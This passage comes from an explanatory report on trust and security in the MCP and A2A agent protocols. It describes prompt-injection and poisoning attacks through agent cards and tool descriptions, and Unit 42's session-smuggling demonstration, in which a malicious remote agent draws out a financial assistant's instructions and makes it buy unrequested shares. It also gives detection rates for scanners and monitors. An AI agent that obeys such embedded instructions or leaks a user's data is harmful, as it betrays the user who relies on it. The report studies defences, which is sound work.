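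The lack of known victims may be due more to the small number of public A2A agents than to any difficulty in the attack. Only 310 public agent cards have been found, so few client agents are likely to be choosing freely among unfamiliar agents. A criminal can also reach far more models through an ordinary web page.

### Which checks stop which attack

Since TLS and signatures don't check a card's content, a client could have a separate program screen each card first. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues built one, SECCARD, which combines fixed rules with a language-model judge. The judge has no tools or memory, so a deceptive card can cause a wrong verdict but can't make the judge send data anywhere.

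The judge was tested on 600 hostile cards, made by altering each of 60 harmless public cards in ten ways. GPT-5.5 caught 97.0% of the hostile cards and wrongly flagged one of the 60 originals, while Mistral Nemo, a small open model, caught 33.7%. Seven of the nine models tested caught more than 80% of the cards with explicit instructions, but only two caught that share of the cards that used inflated claims to improve their ranking. This difference is to be expected, since honest companies also make inflated claims.

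On the 310 real cards, GPT-5.5 flagged 25 of the 28 that people labelled suspicious or malicious, but also 14 that they labelled benign, so about a third of its warnings were false alarms. Some other models were much worse, and Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged nearly half of the benign cards. The test measured only whether a model recognised a hostile card, not whether the card would have misled a client agent.

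With an approved list, an administrator rather than the model decides which agents the client may use. The list has to identify agents by address or key, since anyone can copy a name. The client must also apply the list before the cards reach the model. If it checks the list only when it delegates a task, a poisoned card from a rejected agent can still influence the model.

Skill testing means giving an agent trial tasks before relying on it. Suppose an agent claims always to find the cheapest fare but does so only 60% of the time. If the trials are independent, its chance of passing ten in a row is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. The assistant needs another way to find the cheapest fare in each trial, and the result holds only while the agent behaves the same way in real tasks. An agent can also pass by forwarding the trial to a more competent agent. A criminal can use this method to look skilled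 while reading everything that is forwarded.

| Check | Spoofed card | Exaggerated card | Poisoned card |
|---|---|---|---|
| TLS | Partly. It stops an impostor who intercepts traffic to the genuine domain, but a look-alike domain and a compromised host both have valid certificates. | No. The client has reached the agent that makes the claim. | No. TLS delivers the publisher's hostile text intact. |
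| Signature checking | Mostly, if the client requires a key that it already links to the company. It fails if an intruder can use that key. | No. The agent can sign its own false claims. | Only if an outsider added the text to someone else's signed card. A publisher can sign its own hostile text. |
| Approved list | Mostly, if it lists addresses or keys. A compromised host keeps its place on the list. | Partly. It keeps out strangers, but an approved agent can still overstate its skills. | Partly. It keeps strangers' text from the model if the client applies it first, but an approved agent's card can change. |
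| Skill testing | No. An impostor may do the work well, or forward it to the genuine agent. | Partly. It exposes missing skills where the client can check the answers. | No. The text acts when the model reads the card, whatever the agent can do. |

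## Where the protocols take a remote party's word

Suppose Ana's assistant has the travel company's genuine card, has reached the right address and holds a token with sensible limits. The company's agent can still report a booking it never made, ask for information it doesn't need, or send instructions to the assistant's model. An MCP server that has passed every check can do the same through its tool results.

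### What each side accepts after the checks

The table lists what a server or remote agent tells the other side once they are working together. The last column covers the rules that define each item, and "none" means those rules contain no check that the statement is true.

| Statement | Who makes it | Who could check it | Check in the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP tool result | MCP server | The host or the user, with a second source | Servers must sanitize results. Clients should validate them before the model reads them. |
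| MCP result in a declared format | MCP server | The MCP client, automatically | Servers must follow the format. Clients should check it. |
| MCP report that a call failed | MCP server | The user, by looking at the service directly | As for any result. Clients should also give the error text to the model. |
| MCP request for more input | MCP server | The user, if the host shows it | Clients should show the user what a call will send. |
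| A2A task status, such as "completed" | Remote agent | The client agent or the user, if the work left a trace elsewhere | None |
| A2A artifact | Remote agent | The client agent or the user, with a second source | None |
| A2A task history | Remote agent | A client agent that kept its own copy | Clients must not rely on it being complete, unless the parties have agreed otherwise. |
| A2A request for more input | Remote agent | The client agent or the user | None |
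| A2A request for a credential | Remote agent | The user, on the authorization server's consent page | The request alone grants no permission. By default, the credential travels outside A2A. |
| A2A notice of a task update | Whoever sends it | The client agent | Clients must match it to a task they expect, and should verify the sender. |

The strongest rule about the content of a result is the Model Context Protocol requirement that servers sanitize it. This may help when an honest calendar server passes on a stranger's invitation, but a dishonest server can ignore the rule, and the client has no way to tell. It is also unclear what a server should remove, since a legitimate calendar entry such as "Ring the hotel before noon" is also an instruction.

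The format check is more precise but covers less. Suppose the travel company offers its fare search as an MCP tool and declares that each result contains a price, a currency and a true-or-false field called `cheapest`. The tool returns this:

```
{"price": 240, "currency": "GBP", "cheapest": true}
```

The client can check that the price is a number and that `cheapest` is true or false, so it would reject a price of "about 240". It would accept this result even if the company also had a seat at 180 pounds.

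Error messages deserve more suspicion than they usually get, because MCP's designers intend the model to act on them by correcting its mistake and trying again. In one of the specification's examples, a tool rejects a departure date because it is in the past, and the model can retry with a later one. A dishonest server could likewise report that a search failed because Ana's passport number was missing. A model that retried with the number would be using the mechanism as intended, and the client has no general way to tell which errors are genuine.

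### When a tool changes but its description stays true

Comparing a tool's current description with the one the user approved won't reveal a change in the server's program. Suppose Ana's assistant uses an MCP server with a tool she approved, described as "Sends an email". The developer then updates the server to also send a hidden copy of every message to the developer's own address, leaving the description unchanged.

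The description is still accurate, since the tool does send the email. The name, parameters and annotations haven't changed either. The tool correctly returns "Message sent", and the recipient gets the message as usual. Ana sees nothing odd, and nothing odd appears in the input to her assistant's model. Even a model that resists every poisoned description gives no protection, because no hostile text reaches it.

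If the server runs on Ana's own machine, someone could compare the new code with the old or notice the extra recipient in the outgoing traffic. If it runs on the developer's machines, Ana can do neither. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, points out that a trusted A2A agent can also turn malicious by changing either its card or the logic behind it.

### What "completed" means

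A2A defines the state `TASK_STATE_COMPLETED` to mean that a task has finished successfully. The remote agent sets this state, so that agent also decides what counts as success.

The remote agent may not check carefully before it reports a task as completed. Ghumare shows a small server program, cut down from one of the A2A project's own samples. The program passes the user's message to the agent, wraps whatever comes back in an artifact, and sets the task to completed with the message "Done!", without examining the result. This is reasonable in a teaching example. But if the travel company's developer kept the same structure, and the company's model wrote an apology because the airline's system was down, Ana's assistant would receive the apology as the output of a completed task.

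The sample client in the same guide also trusts the state the remote party reports. When it receives one of the four final states (completed, failed, canceled or rejected), it treats the task as over.

The client also can't reopen a completed task, because the remote agent must refuse further messages to it. If Ana finds that the airline has no record of her booking, her assistant has to start a new task, which can refer to the old one. The status has fields for a state, a message and a time, all of which the agent supplies. It has no standard field for evidence, such as a confirmation from the airline, though an agent could include that in an artifact.

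Cancellation works the same way. The assistant can ask the agent to cancel the booking, and the agent may reply that the task is canceled, but the reply doesn't prove that the agent stopped the purchase.

For testing an agent before release, Ghumare recommends the A2A Inspector, which displays the agent's raw messages beside a validation report, and a testing kit that the project runs against its own libraries. These tools help find malformed cards and messages in the wrong order. An agent could presumably still do well on them if it answered every request with a well-formed "completed" and an invented result.

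### Deceit, error and compromise

If 240 pounds was not the cheapest fare, the company may have lied, its model may have made a mistake, or an intruder who controls the agent may have sent the false confirmation. These causes call for different responses, but the message is the same in each case.

Reputation and contracts work better against deceit than against errors, because the company knows when it is deceiving someone but may not know that its model misreads some tables. The prospect of paying compensation does give it a reason to test for such errors. An honest company will also want to correct the mistake, so a complaint from Ana may be enough. Asking the agent to check its answer again can also catch an error, but it doesn't help if the agent is lying.

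An intruder who compromises a company's agent gains whatever trust the company has earned, so the company's good record becomes misleading. The company is also a victim and will probably help once it finds out.

With language models, deceit and error are harder to tell apart. A model can report a search it never ran, even if nobody at the company told it to lie or gains from the false report. So Ana's assistant can't rely on the company's good intentions, because they don't determine what the model writes.

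### Why A2A agents need not reveal how they work

A2A deliberately lets agents keep their internal workings hidden, a design called opaque execution, which makes false reports harder to catch. This design lets the travel company keep its supplier contracts and its method of ranking fares private. The company can also replace its language model or rewrite its search without breaking the connection to anyone's assistant. Li and colleagues mention this benefit alongside privacy and intellectual property.

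Opacity also protects Ana, because her assistant can book a flight without giving the travel company access to her calendar, her other conversations or the list of tools the assistant could use.

How hard it is to check an agent's claim depends on the claim. Ana can check that a reservation exists, because the airline has a record of it. To check that the fare was the cheapest, she needs someone to repeat the search before prices change. If her assistant did this every time, delegating the work would save little. For some claims, she has no record to examine. The agent might report that it compared forty airlines, that a person reviewed the itinerary, or that it has deleted her passport details.

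Abolishing opacity would only partly help. If A2A required the agent to send a log of its searches, a dishonest agent could invent one. A long log would still give the assistant more to compare with other sources, and inventing a consistent one would take some effort. Evidence from another party is stronger. A fare quotation signed by the airline would show that the airline offered that fare, though another airline might have offered a lower one. The principle of opaque execution allows an agent to supply such evidence voluntarily, and a client could prefer agents that do.

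Even an honest company may have trouble reconstructing what went wrong. A single request can pass through A2A to an agent that calls several MCP servers, and Ghumare reports that developers complain about having to record each layer separately. A2A's task identifiers help connect the A2A records. The task history is less dependable because the remote agent chooses which messages to keep.

### When the other side asks for information

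A request for information also implies that the task requires it. The travel company needs Ana's name as it appears in her passport, but it has much less reason to ask who employs her or what else is in her calendar that month.

Both protocols give the other side a routine way to ask. Under the July 2026 version of MCP, a server can answer a tool call with a request for more input. The dishonest restaurant server might send this when Ana's assistant tries to book a table:

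```
{"resultType": "input_required",
 "inputRequests": {
   "diner_details": {
     "method": "elicitation/create",
     "params": {
       "mode": "form",
       "message": "Please enter your date of birth to hold the table.",
       "requestedSchema": {
         "type": "object",
         "properties": {"date_of_birth": {"type": "string"}},
         "required": ["date_of_birth"]}}}},
 "requestState": "<text for the client to send back>"}
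```

The host can show Ana the form. If she fills it in, the MCP client repeats the original call with her answer and the `requestState` text attached. The form specifies the kind of answer required, and a program can check that her answer fits. But Ana has to judge whether a restaurant needs her date of birth, and she may well do so without much thought because the request arrives in the middle of something she asked for.

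In A2A, the remote agent sets the task to `TASK_STATE_INPUT_REQUIRED`, explains in a message what it wants, and waits for another message with the same task identifier. The definition of this state refers to user input, but the client agent sends the reply, and its messages have the role "user" whoever wrote them. The assistant's model may therefore answer from what it already knows without asking Ana. This is convenient when the question is whether she prefers a morning flight, but dangerous when the question is broader, because the assistant could disclose information from her calendar or the rest of the conversation.

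The stricter rules for credentials apply when an agent uses the separate state for authorization. A dishonest agent could avoid them by setting the ordinary input state and asking in plain English for the password to Ana's airline account. A program can recognise the authorization state from a single field, but it has to interpret the message's text to recognise this request.

### Agent session smuggling

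In October 2025, Unit 42 demonstrated an attack it calls agent session smuggling. A hostile remote agent accepts an ordinary task, then sends the client agent extra questions or instructions before returning the expected answer.

The researchers built two agents that communicated through A2A. The client agent was a financial assistant with access to a user's investments. The remote agent was a research assistant that supplied market news, and it was malicious. The first demonstration was an attempt to steal information:

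1. The user asked the financial assistant for her investment portfolio and profile, which became part of the conversation.
2. She then asked for a briefing on news about the AI market, and the financial assistant passed this request to the research assistant.
3. The research assistant replied with a series of harmless-looking questions, as if to clarify the request.
4. The financial assistant answered them. Bit by bit, it disclosed the earlier conversation, its own system instructions, and the names and parameters of its tools.
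5. The research assistant returned the briefing.

The financial assistant's activity log contains 17 entries between the original query and the final answer. The user could see these exchanges only because the researchers used a developer's interface that displays every internal step. An ordinary chat window would probably have shown her only the briefing.

In the second demonstration, the research assistant supplied the news but also sent what it presented as further processing requirements. The financial assistant followed them and used its `buy_stock` tool to buy ten shares the user had not asked for. This attack assumes that the hostile agent already knows which tools the client has, which it could have learned from public information or from the first attack.

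An agent that gets only one reply has to guess what tools the client has and how to phrase the instruction, but over several turns it can ask first. It can also split a suspicious request into questions that each look reasonable, which a filter that examines one message at a time may miss, and it can try a different approach after a refusal. Unit 42 also cites research in which people talked language models out of their safety rules more easily over several turns than in one, though persuading a model as its user is not quite the same as persuading it as another agent.

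The number of attempts matters too. Suppose a hostile message has a 10% chance of success, a figure chosen only for illustration, and the hostile agent can send eight of them in one task. If the attempts are independent:

P(at least one success) = 1 − 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.57

As with poisoned tool descriptions, real attempts aren't independent, so the figure could be closer to 10%. But a hostile agent that learns from each refusal may do better than 57%.

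Unit 42 shows one successful run of each attack and gives no success rate. It had not seen the attack outside its own tests, and it recommends its parent company's products as a defence. The mechanism is still credible, because the financial assistant held private data, could trade without asking the user, and trusted another company's agent by default. Unit 42 considers the risk lower when one administrator controls all the agents, but A2A is meant for agents that belong to different organisations.

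The attack is easier in A2A, but it is also possible in MCP. Long conversations are more natural in A2A, and an assistant may explain itself more readily to a remote agent presented as a colleague than to a tool. Unit 42 overstates the difference when it argues that the attack exploits A2A in ways that are impossible in MCP. It reasons that MCP servers generally keep no record between calls and don't use AI models. But an MCP server can run a language model behind its tools, and MCP still had session identifiers when the report appeared. The July 2026 version removed them, but it lets a server request more input before it finishes a call.

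### Six attacks on A2A's sample software

Besides imitation agent cards, Li and colleagues tested five attacks that begin after a client has found an agent. They took the A2A project's official sample system, in which a host agent receives the user's request and passes it on to three remote agents, all running on Gemini 2.5 Flash. They adapted it to travel, healthcare and finance. For each field they used 100 harmless tasks and, for four of the five attacks, 100 hostile test cases:

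| Attack | Attacker | What the attacker does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability cloaking | Remote agent | Behaves differently from its card | 100% |
| Script injection | Remote agent | Returns an artifact that contains active content | 100% |
| Request forgery | User | Has a remote agent fetch an internal address | 100% |
| Endless cycle | User | Makes two agents refine each other's answers without end | 100% |
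| Task flooding | User | Leaves many tasks waiting for input | 100% |

The attacker is a remote agent only in the first two. In both, what the researchers counted as success affects what the 100% means.

The capability cloaking attack replaced one remote agent with another that looked harmless on its card but invented all its answers. The attack counted as a success if the system did not detect this. The quality score on harmless tasks fell from 0.853 to 0.682 in travel, from 0.872 to 0.595 in healthcare and from 0.962 to 0.749 in finance, a loss of between a fifth and a third. Some loss was inevitable because one agent's answers were all invented.

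The cloaked agent also made no effort to deceive. Its instructions were to multiply every number by a factor between 100 and 1,000 and to label each answer as a security demonstration with fabricated data. A system that continues after reading such a label is unlikely to notice a plausible lie. But the test doesn't show how well a system with some form of checking would handle either kind of false answer. This agent also only gave false answers, while the researchers' definition of cloaking includes agents that perform hidden actions.

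In the script-injection test, the remote agent returned a document with added content that a browser might run as a script. The researchers counted a success if the document reached the client agent with a marker string still in it, so the result shows only that the sample system didn't filter artifacts. Whether a script would run in a user's browser depends on the software that displays the document. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, a commonly used filter, made little difference, and 91% to 94% of these attacks still succeeded. But the researchers had placed it where the user's messages enter the system, so a filter between the agents might do better.

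Li and colleagues tested demonstration software, not the products that companies have built on A2A. Their evidence is therefore narrower than their conclusion that current A2A deployments lack strong safeguards in the protocol. It does suggest that a developer who starts from the official samples has to add these safeguards.

### Whether a protocol should deal with honesty

One view is that A2A and MCP, like HTTP, need only carry messages between parties that can prove who they are. HTTP delivers false news stories as well as true ones, and nobody considers this a defect in HTTP. On this view, the application, the user and ultimately the courts should decide whether to believe a message. Palo Alto Networks comes close to this position when it attributes A2A's risks to how people implement and use it. Its Unit 42 researchers likewise stress that session smuggling reveals no vulnerability in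 A2A itself.

This argument works well for plain falsehoods. No protocol could check whether a fare to Lisbon is the cheapest, and a check for fares would be no use for medical records or stock prices. A travel website could also lie to Ana about its cheapest seat. Even here, the comparison is a little generous to the protocols, because a website would probably show her a page of fares, some of which might look odd, whereas her assistant does the looking for her and gives her one sentence.

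The argument is much weaker when the message contains an instruction, because what the message can cause then matters as well as whether it is true. A false story on a newspaper's website can mislead a reader, but it can't make her browser buy shares. The research assistant's text made the financial assistant buy shares because the financial assistant was a model that could act on what it read.

The history of the web supports this distinction. Web pages can contain programs, and attackers learned to insert their own programs into other people's pages. Li and colleagues compare their script-injection attack to this. Browser makers and standards bodies responded with rules, some of them sent in HTTP headers, that limit what a page's content may do, such as which other sites a script can read from. These rules don't check whether what a page says is true, so the claim that "HTTP doesn't check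 content" is correct about honesty but not about harmful behaviour.

Agents can't simply copy that solution. A browser can tell a script from a paragraph because the two have different formats, but a model might still obey a reply that A2A had labeled as information only. The program around the model could use the label, for example to refuse to place an order that only a remote agent had asked for. The client's developer would have to build that restriction on the agent's powers whatever the protocol contained.

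Li and colleagues nevertheless want the protocol to do more, citing how HTTPS strengthened HTTP. But HTTPS added proof of identity and protection against alteration, and both protocols already use it. The cloaked agent would pass any such check because it was the agent on the card. They also propose attestation of what an agent can do, which HTTPS doesn't provide. That might expose an agent whose software doesn't match its card, but it wouldn't expose a false answer from software that does.

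Their own results are also a reason not to put too much of the blame on A2A. They repeated three of the attacks, including script injection, on agents built with LangGraph, a framework for connecting agents inside one application, and all three succeeded every time. The weakness seems to be that in many systems, one agent passes on whatever another returns. They propose, among other remedies, that the host agent's developer instruct it to remove active content, which requires no change to the protocol.

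MCP requires servers to sanitize their results, which departs from the strict HTTP position that content is not the protocol's concern. This duty is binding on the server, which may be dishonest, but only recommended for the client, which has the stronger reason to carry it out.

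## Outside checks: registries, pinning, attestation and runtime limits

Companies and researchers have built checks around MCP and A2A that cover some of what the protocols leave to trust. Each check moves the trust to someone else, such as the operator of a registry or the person who wrote a rule:

| Check | Input | Output | Who must now be trusted | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registry | A publisher's login or signature | A server name tied to an account or domain | The registry's operator | Running in preview for MCP |
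| Pinning | A tool definition or card, and a hash of the approved version | Same or changed | Whoever approved the first version | Available in add-on tools |
| Signed tool definition | The definition, a signature and a public key | The key's holder signed this version | Whoever vouches for the key | Proposal with demonstration code |
| Workload binding | An agent card and its server's certificate | An approved account serves this card | The platform's administrators | Open-source development |
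| Agent credential | A card signed by a registry, and proof of a private key | The agent holds the key named in the card | The registry | Internet-Draft |
| Scanning | The text of a definition or call | Suspicious or not | The scanner's maker | In use |
| Data-flow limit | Where data came from and where it is going | Allow or block | Whoever wrote the labels and rules | Research systems |

### What the MCP Registry verifies

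The official MCP Registry, backed by Anthropic, GitHub, Microsoft and others, is a public catalogue of MCP servers. Each entry gives a server's name, where to find it and how to start it. The server's program is stored elsewhere, for example on npm or PyPI, two large public collections of software packages.

Every server name begins with a namespace, a prefix that the publisher must prove they control. Model Context Protocol describes three ways to do this:

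- Alice logs in with her GitHub account and may then publish under `io.github.alice/`.
- The owner of `calendar.example` puts a public key in the domain's DNS records, the directory entries that tell computers where to find it, and may then publish under `example.calendar/`.
- The same owner puts the key in a file at a fixed address on the domain's website.

With either domain method, the publisher signs a timestamp with the matching private key, and the Registry checks the signature against the key it found on the domain.

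The Registry also has to stop Alice from listing someone else's package as her own. MCP Registry's *Package Types* requires the package to contain the server's name, which only someone with edit access can add.

An entry therefore proves that the publisher controls a certain domain or account, which is roughly what a TLS certificate proves. A criminal with a look-alike domain can pass the same check.

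The Registry's own software has also had flaws. OSV's *CVE-2026-45781* describes one that affected container images, which package programs with everything they need to run. Before version 1.7.9, if the service hosting an image refused the Registry's request because of too many requests, the Registry skipped the ownership check and accepted the entry. GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Modelcontextprotocol/Registry package* (2026) describes another flaw. Separate copies of the Registry accepted login tokens with the same audience, so the operator of a hostile copy could reuse a victim's token to publish under the victim's GitHub name.

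### What the MCP Registry does not review

The MCP Registry doesn't scan code. The project leaves that to the package collections and to aggregators, the marketplaces that copy the Registry's entries. Antanavicius, speaking for the project, told the software security company Socket that the project had also put off countermeasures against tool poisoning until after its first version.

The MCP Registry's *Moderation Policy* advises users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation". The maintainers remove malware and spam when they find it, but they keep servers with security vulnerabilities. A removed server's entry stays readable with the status "deleted", and each aggregator decides whether to drop the entry.

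A publisher can't change a version's registry entry once it is public, but a remote server at the listed address can still change its tool descriptions.

The Registry's maintainers also don't intend hosts to read it directly. Ana's assistant is meant to use an aggregator's catalogue instead, so she depends on that aggregator's standards. For example, GitHub's *How to find, install, and manage MCP servers* tells publishers to email GitHub to request inclusion in its catalogue.

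A2A appears to have no official public registry of this kind. A company can run its own and set the conditions for entry. *MCPGuard* (2025) summarises a proposal for multi-agent systems in which an administrator controls the tool registry. The administrator can test a tool before admitting it, which is a stronger check than proof of namespace ownership. But the approval gives little assurance to outsiders who don't know the administrator.

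### How pinning detects a changed description

For Ana's email tool, pinning (checking each new definition against a stored fingerprint of the approved one) could work like this:

1. Ana approves the tool. The host writes the whole definition in a standard form and computes its SHA-256 hash.
2. The host stores the hash and the approved text, together with the server's address and the tool's name.
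3. Whenever the MCP client fetches the tool list again, the host computes a new hash and compares it with the stored one.
4. If they differ, the host keeps the new definition away from the model and shows Ana what changed.

Suppose the developer changes the tool twice (the hashes are invented and shortened):

| Date | Description | What the program does | Hash | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 October | "Sends an email" | Sends the email | `4e1b...` | Ana approves it |
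| 8 October | The same, plus an instruction to copy in a stranger | Sends the email | `c07a...` | The host blocks it |
| 15 October | "Sends an email" | Sends the email and a hidden copy to the developer | `4e1b...` | The host accepts it |

The host misses the third version because it hashes only the definition, which again matches the approved text. The host could also store a hash of the program file, but only for a local server.

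The comparison has to cover every field the model reads and continue for as long as Ana uses the server. A narrower test can miss changes. *Exposed by Design* (2026) surveys MCP servers on the internet with a scanner that fetches each tool list twice, either 30 seconds apart or before and after a tool call. The scanner compares the tools' names and a hash of their schemas, and records an attack only if the server sent no notice of the change. A hostile server could avoid detection by waiting a minute or by announcing the change.

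Pinning also preserves whatever the user first approved, an approach known as trust on first use. If the description was already poisoned on 1 October, the host will preserve the poisoned version.

A host can pin an agent card in the same way, but some servers adjust their card for each request, which would set off constant alarms. Pinning the provider's signing key avoids this, but the host then accepts any card signed with that key, including a dishonest update by the provider.

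### Who should do the pinning

*ChainWatch* (2026) notes that MCP clients have no built-in alert for changed definitions. Add-on tools fill part of this gap. Trail of Bits' *We built the security layer MCP always needed* (2025) introduces mcp-context-protector, a wrapper between the host and a server. It pins the server's tool descriptions and general instructions. *MCP-DPT* (2026) lists MCP-Scan, which checks a client's settings and tool definitions for problems, including changes made after approval.

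None of the twelve set-ups that Shaikh and Montaruli tested in July compared definitions over time. The researchers filed five reports about this and related weaknesses with four organisations, which rejected all five:

- The maintainers of MCP's official software replied that the protection against changed tools is "host-side review of tool calls".
- LangChain replied that its library should pass on exactly what the server supplies.
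- Microsoft replied that the documentation for its AutoGen framework treats MCP servers as trusted.
- deepset, which makes the Haystack framework, expects users to vet a server as they would any other outside service.

Each reply is defensible, since a general-purpose library can't know which servers its users trust, but together they leave the checking to whoever builds the final application. Shaikh and Montaruli found that all twelve set-ups fetched the tool list at most once per session, so comparing hashes would take almost no time.

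### Signed tool definitions

A pin can show that a definition changed but not who changed it. Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025), in *ETDI*, propose adding signatures to MCP for this purpose. Under the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface, the provider signs the tool's name, description, schemas, version number and required permissions together. The client then does the following:

1. It checks the signature with the provider's public key and rejects the definition if the check fails.
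2. If the tool is new, it asks the user to approve it.
3. If the version number is higher than the approved one, it asks again.
4. If the version number is the same but the hash differs, it warns of tampering and asks again.
5. It stores the new version number and hash.

If the version number is lower than the approved one, the example code logs a warning and leaves the decision to the client's policy. That case needs a firm rule, because an attacker might otherwise replay an old, correctly signed version with a known flaw.

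Bhatt and colleagues use "tool poisoning" to mean a tool that impersonates another provider's tool. Signatures prevent this if the client has the right key, but a provider can still sign a description that contains hostile instructions.

Bhatt and colleagues' own example of a change after approval shows another limit of ETDI. The developer of a wallpaper tool alters the program on the server to search the user's documents, but keeps the tool's name and version number. ETDI requires a new signed version whenever a tool's function changes, but it relies on the dishonest developer to comply. Bhatt and colleagues suggest including a hash of the interface between the tool and the service behind it. This would reveal a new type of request to that service, but not a program that secretly does more with the requests it already receives.

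As with agent cards, the client also needs a trustworthy source for the provider's key. In one version of ETDI, an OAuth identity provider approves each tool and can later withdraw approval, so the client must now trust that identity provider. Bhatt and colleagues published demonstration code, but their paper contains no measurements of delay or resistance to attacks. MCP's July 2026 version doesn't include signed tool definitions.

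### Tying an agent card to a running program

The link that Kagenti makes between an agent card and a service account is a form of attestation. It covers agents that run on Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many machines, and Red Hat describes the steps:

1. An administrator decides which service account may serve the card. A service account is an identity that Kubernetes gives to a program.
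2. When the agent starts, an identity service called SPIRE issues it a certificate that names its service account.
3. A helper program signs the card with the certificate's private key and attaches the certificate.
4. Kagenti checks the signature, traces the certificate back to SPIRE and compares the account with the approved one.

The signer can't just point to a key of its own, as it can with the key address in an ordinary A2A signature, because the certificates Kagenti accepts are set in advance.

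If the accounts don't match in audit mode, Kagenti records a warning but still trusts the card, so a company can find mistakes before it starts blocking agents. In strict mode, Kagenti marks the card as untrusted and can cut the agent off from most of the network.

The check identifies the account a program runs under but doesn't examine what the program does. If the travel company's developers install a new version that hides cheap fares, it runs under the same account and passes. Red Hat acknowledges a related gap, which is that an intruder could alter the card while the company's systems are building the software. Red Hat is exploring the use of Sigstore, a service for signing software, to record which build process produced each card.

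Kagenti's code includes the binding and a basic network restriction, but the Sigstore check and finer rules about who may call an agent are still planned. Red Hat presents this as development work, not part of a supported product. Even if the travel company shared the result, Ana's assistant would have to trust administrators who work for the company it is trying to check.

### A credential issued by a registry

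*SD Agent* (Nandakumar and Jennings, 2026), an Internet-Draft from two Cisco engineers, proposes a card signed by a registry rather than by the agent's provider. An agent registers its skills and a public key. The registry returns a signed card that contains the key and an expiry date. When the agent presents the card, it also signs a short message with the matching private key.

This improves on ordinary A2A card signatures in two ways. An impostor who copies the card can't present it without the private key. The expiry date limits how long an old card can circulate, though the example in the draft is valid for a year.

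The client now has to trust the registry to identify the agent correctly and to protect its own signing key. The registry's signature doesn't show whether anyone tested the skills, since the agent supplied the list. The draft lets an agent hide its skills from some callers, but the description is always visible, so a hostile instruction in the description would still reach the client's model.

The proposal is at an early stage. Its example uses A2A 0.2.9, which is older than the stable version, and the February 2026 text expired on 1 September. An Internet-Draft is a working document that anyone may submit, and publication doesn't mean the Internet Engineering Task Force has adopted it.

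### What scanners miss

The simple scanner that Shaikh and Montaruli built, which caught fewer than half of their attack scenarios, combined three checks:

| Check | Attack scenarios rejected | Harmless descriptions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Wording that resembles an instruction | 20 of 45 | 6 of 125 |
| Encoded text | 0 of 45 | 1 of 125 |
| More than 500 characters | 2 of 45 | 3 of 125 |
| Any of the three | 20 of 45 | 9 of 125 |

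On this sample, the first check produced every detection and the other two only added false alarms. The check for encoded text failed because the attacks used an encoding it didn't cover. Other attacks went undetected because they were phrased as company policy, written in another language or hidden in invisible characters. Six of the nine false alarms came from descriptions that legitimately referred to another tool from the same server.

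Commercial scanners did no better against a newer attack. *OverServe* (2026) describes tools designed to make an agent waste money on unnecessary calls. Five scanners, including ones from Cisco and Lasso Security, flagged none of the 22 tools. Of four research detectors, the best flagged six. Scanners trained to look for theft may have missed these tools because they don't steal anything. Attackers can still choose goals that scanners overlook.

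In *FlowGuard*, An, Chen and colleagues (2026) see a general weakness in scanners that look for suspicious wording instead of checking what a program does. For example, *VIPER-MCP* (2026) reports that Cisco's scanner labelled legitimate tools unsafe because their descriptions mentioned powerful functions. VIPER-MCP's own tool traces how data moves through a server's code, then runs the server to confirm each suspected flaw. It raised no false alarms on the harmless test servers. But it looks for programming mistakes and misses some types of them. It also needs the server's code, which Ana doesn't have for a remote server.

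### Stopping a harmful call

A monitor can also examine each tool call as the agent makes it. The monitor often runs in a gateway, a program that all MCP traffic passes through, so the gateway's operator can read the traffic and has to be trusted with it.

MTGuard, one such monitor, checks a call's arguments beforehand, watches what the software does during the call and inspects the result afterwards. According to Promptfoo's *Incomplete MCP Tool-Call Attack Detection*, researchers tested it on agents for web browsing and financial analysis in 99 attack cases, which produced 240 unsafe calls. MTGuard flagged 116 of them, or 48.3%. The better of the existing systems tested alongside it flagged 20, or 8.3%.

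MTGuard is a clear improvement over that system, but it missed 124 unsafe calls. It also didn't block any during the test, because the researchers recorded its decisions and let every call proceed. Some warnings came only after the damage, when it would be too late to stop an email, for example. Promptfoo gives neither a false-alarm rate nor a figure for the added delay, and recommends measuring both before deploying such a monitor. Without a false-alarm rate, the 48.3% is hard to judge, since a monitor that flagged every call would reach 100%.

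### Limiting which data can reach which tool

Unlike scanners and monitors, a data-flow limit doesn't have to recognise an attack, because it depends only on where data came from and where it is going.

*Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) examines data thefts that end with the agent sending private data out, after a series of calls that may each look harmless alone. A rule against passing private data to outside tools blocks that last stage, even if the model has treated everything the attacker wrote as true.

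For Ana's trip, the host could attach a label to each piece of data and apply rules like these:

| Data | Source | Calendar server | Travel company | Restaurant server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment details | Calendar | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |
| Ana's name | Her profile | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Travel dates | Worked out from the calendar | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |
| Price limit | Ana's request | Blocked | Allowed | Blocked |

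If the restaurant server's description leads the model to include Ana's appointments in a table booking, the host blocks the call. The rules can also restrict which sources may fill a field. If the passenger's name must come from Ana's profile, the stranger's calendar invitation can't put another person on her ticket.

The travel dates show why such rules are hard to write. The assistant worked them out from private appointments, so a strict system would treat them as private and block the booking. The host needs an exception, and a narrow one is much safer than a broad one. If the exception allows only two different dates from Monday to Friday of that week, there are ten possible pairs, so a hostile instruction can reveal very little through the choice of dates. A broader exception that lets the model send the travel company a free-text message could reveal a whole appointment.

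*A2M* (2026) tests attacks on the language model GLM-4.6 with and without a control modelled on FIDES, a research system that tracks labels through an agent's work. For three kinds of attack, the control reduced the success rate from 65.9% to 20.6%, from 64.3% to 22.9% and from 92.9% to 11.1%. In another attack, meant to run up costs, the average number of tool calls fell from 26.9 to 8.8.

Attacks still succeed too often for a system that handles payments. These figures also don't count the legitimate tasks that the control blocked, and blocking such tasks is the main drawback of a strict rule. Bhatt and colleagues, who propose a similar rule engine for MCP, add that each check delays the call and that writing good rules takes expertise.

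A data-flow limit also can't control what an approved recipient does with the data. The email tool that sends its developer a hidden copy has to receive Ana's messages to send them, so the host can only restrict which messages she sends through it.

### Whether people read approval prompts

Several of these checks end by asking the user, which invites the objection that people who see many harmless prompts stop reading them.

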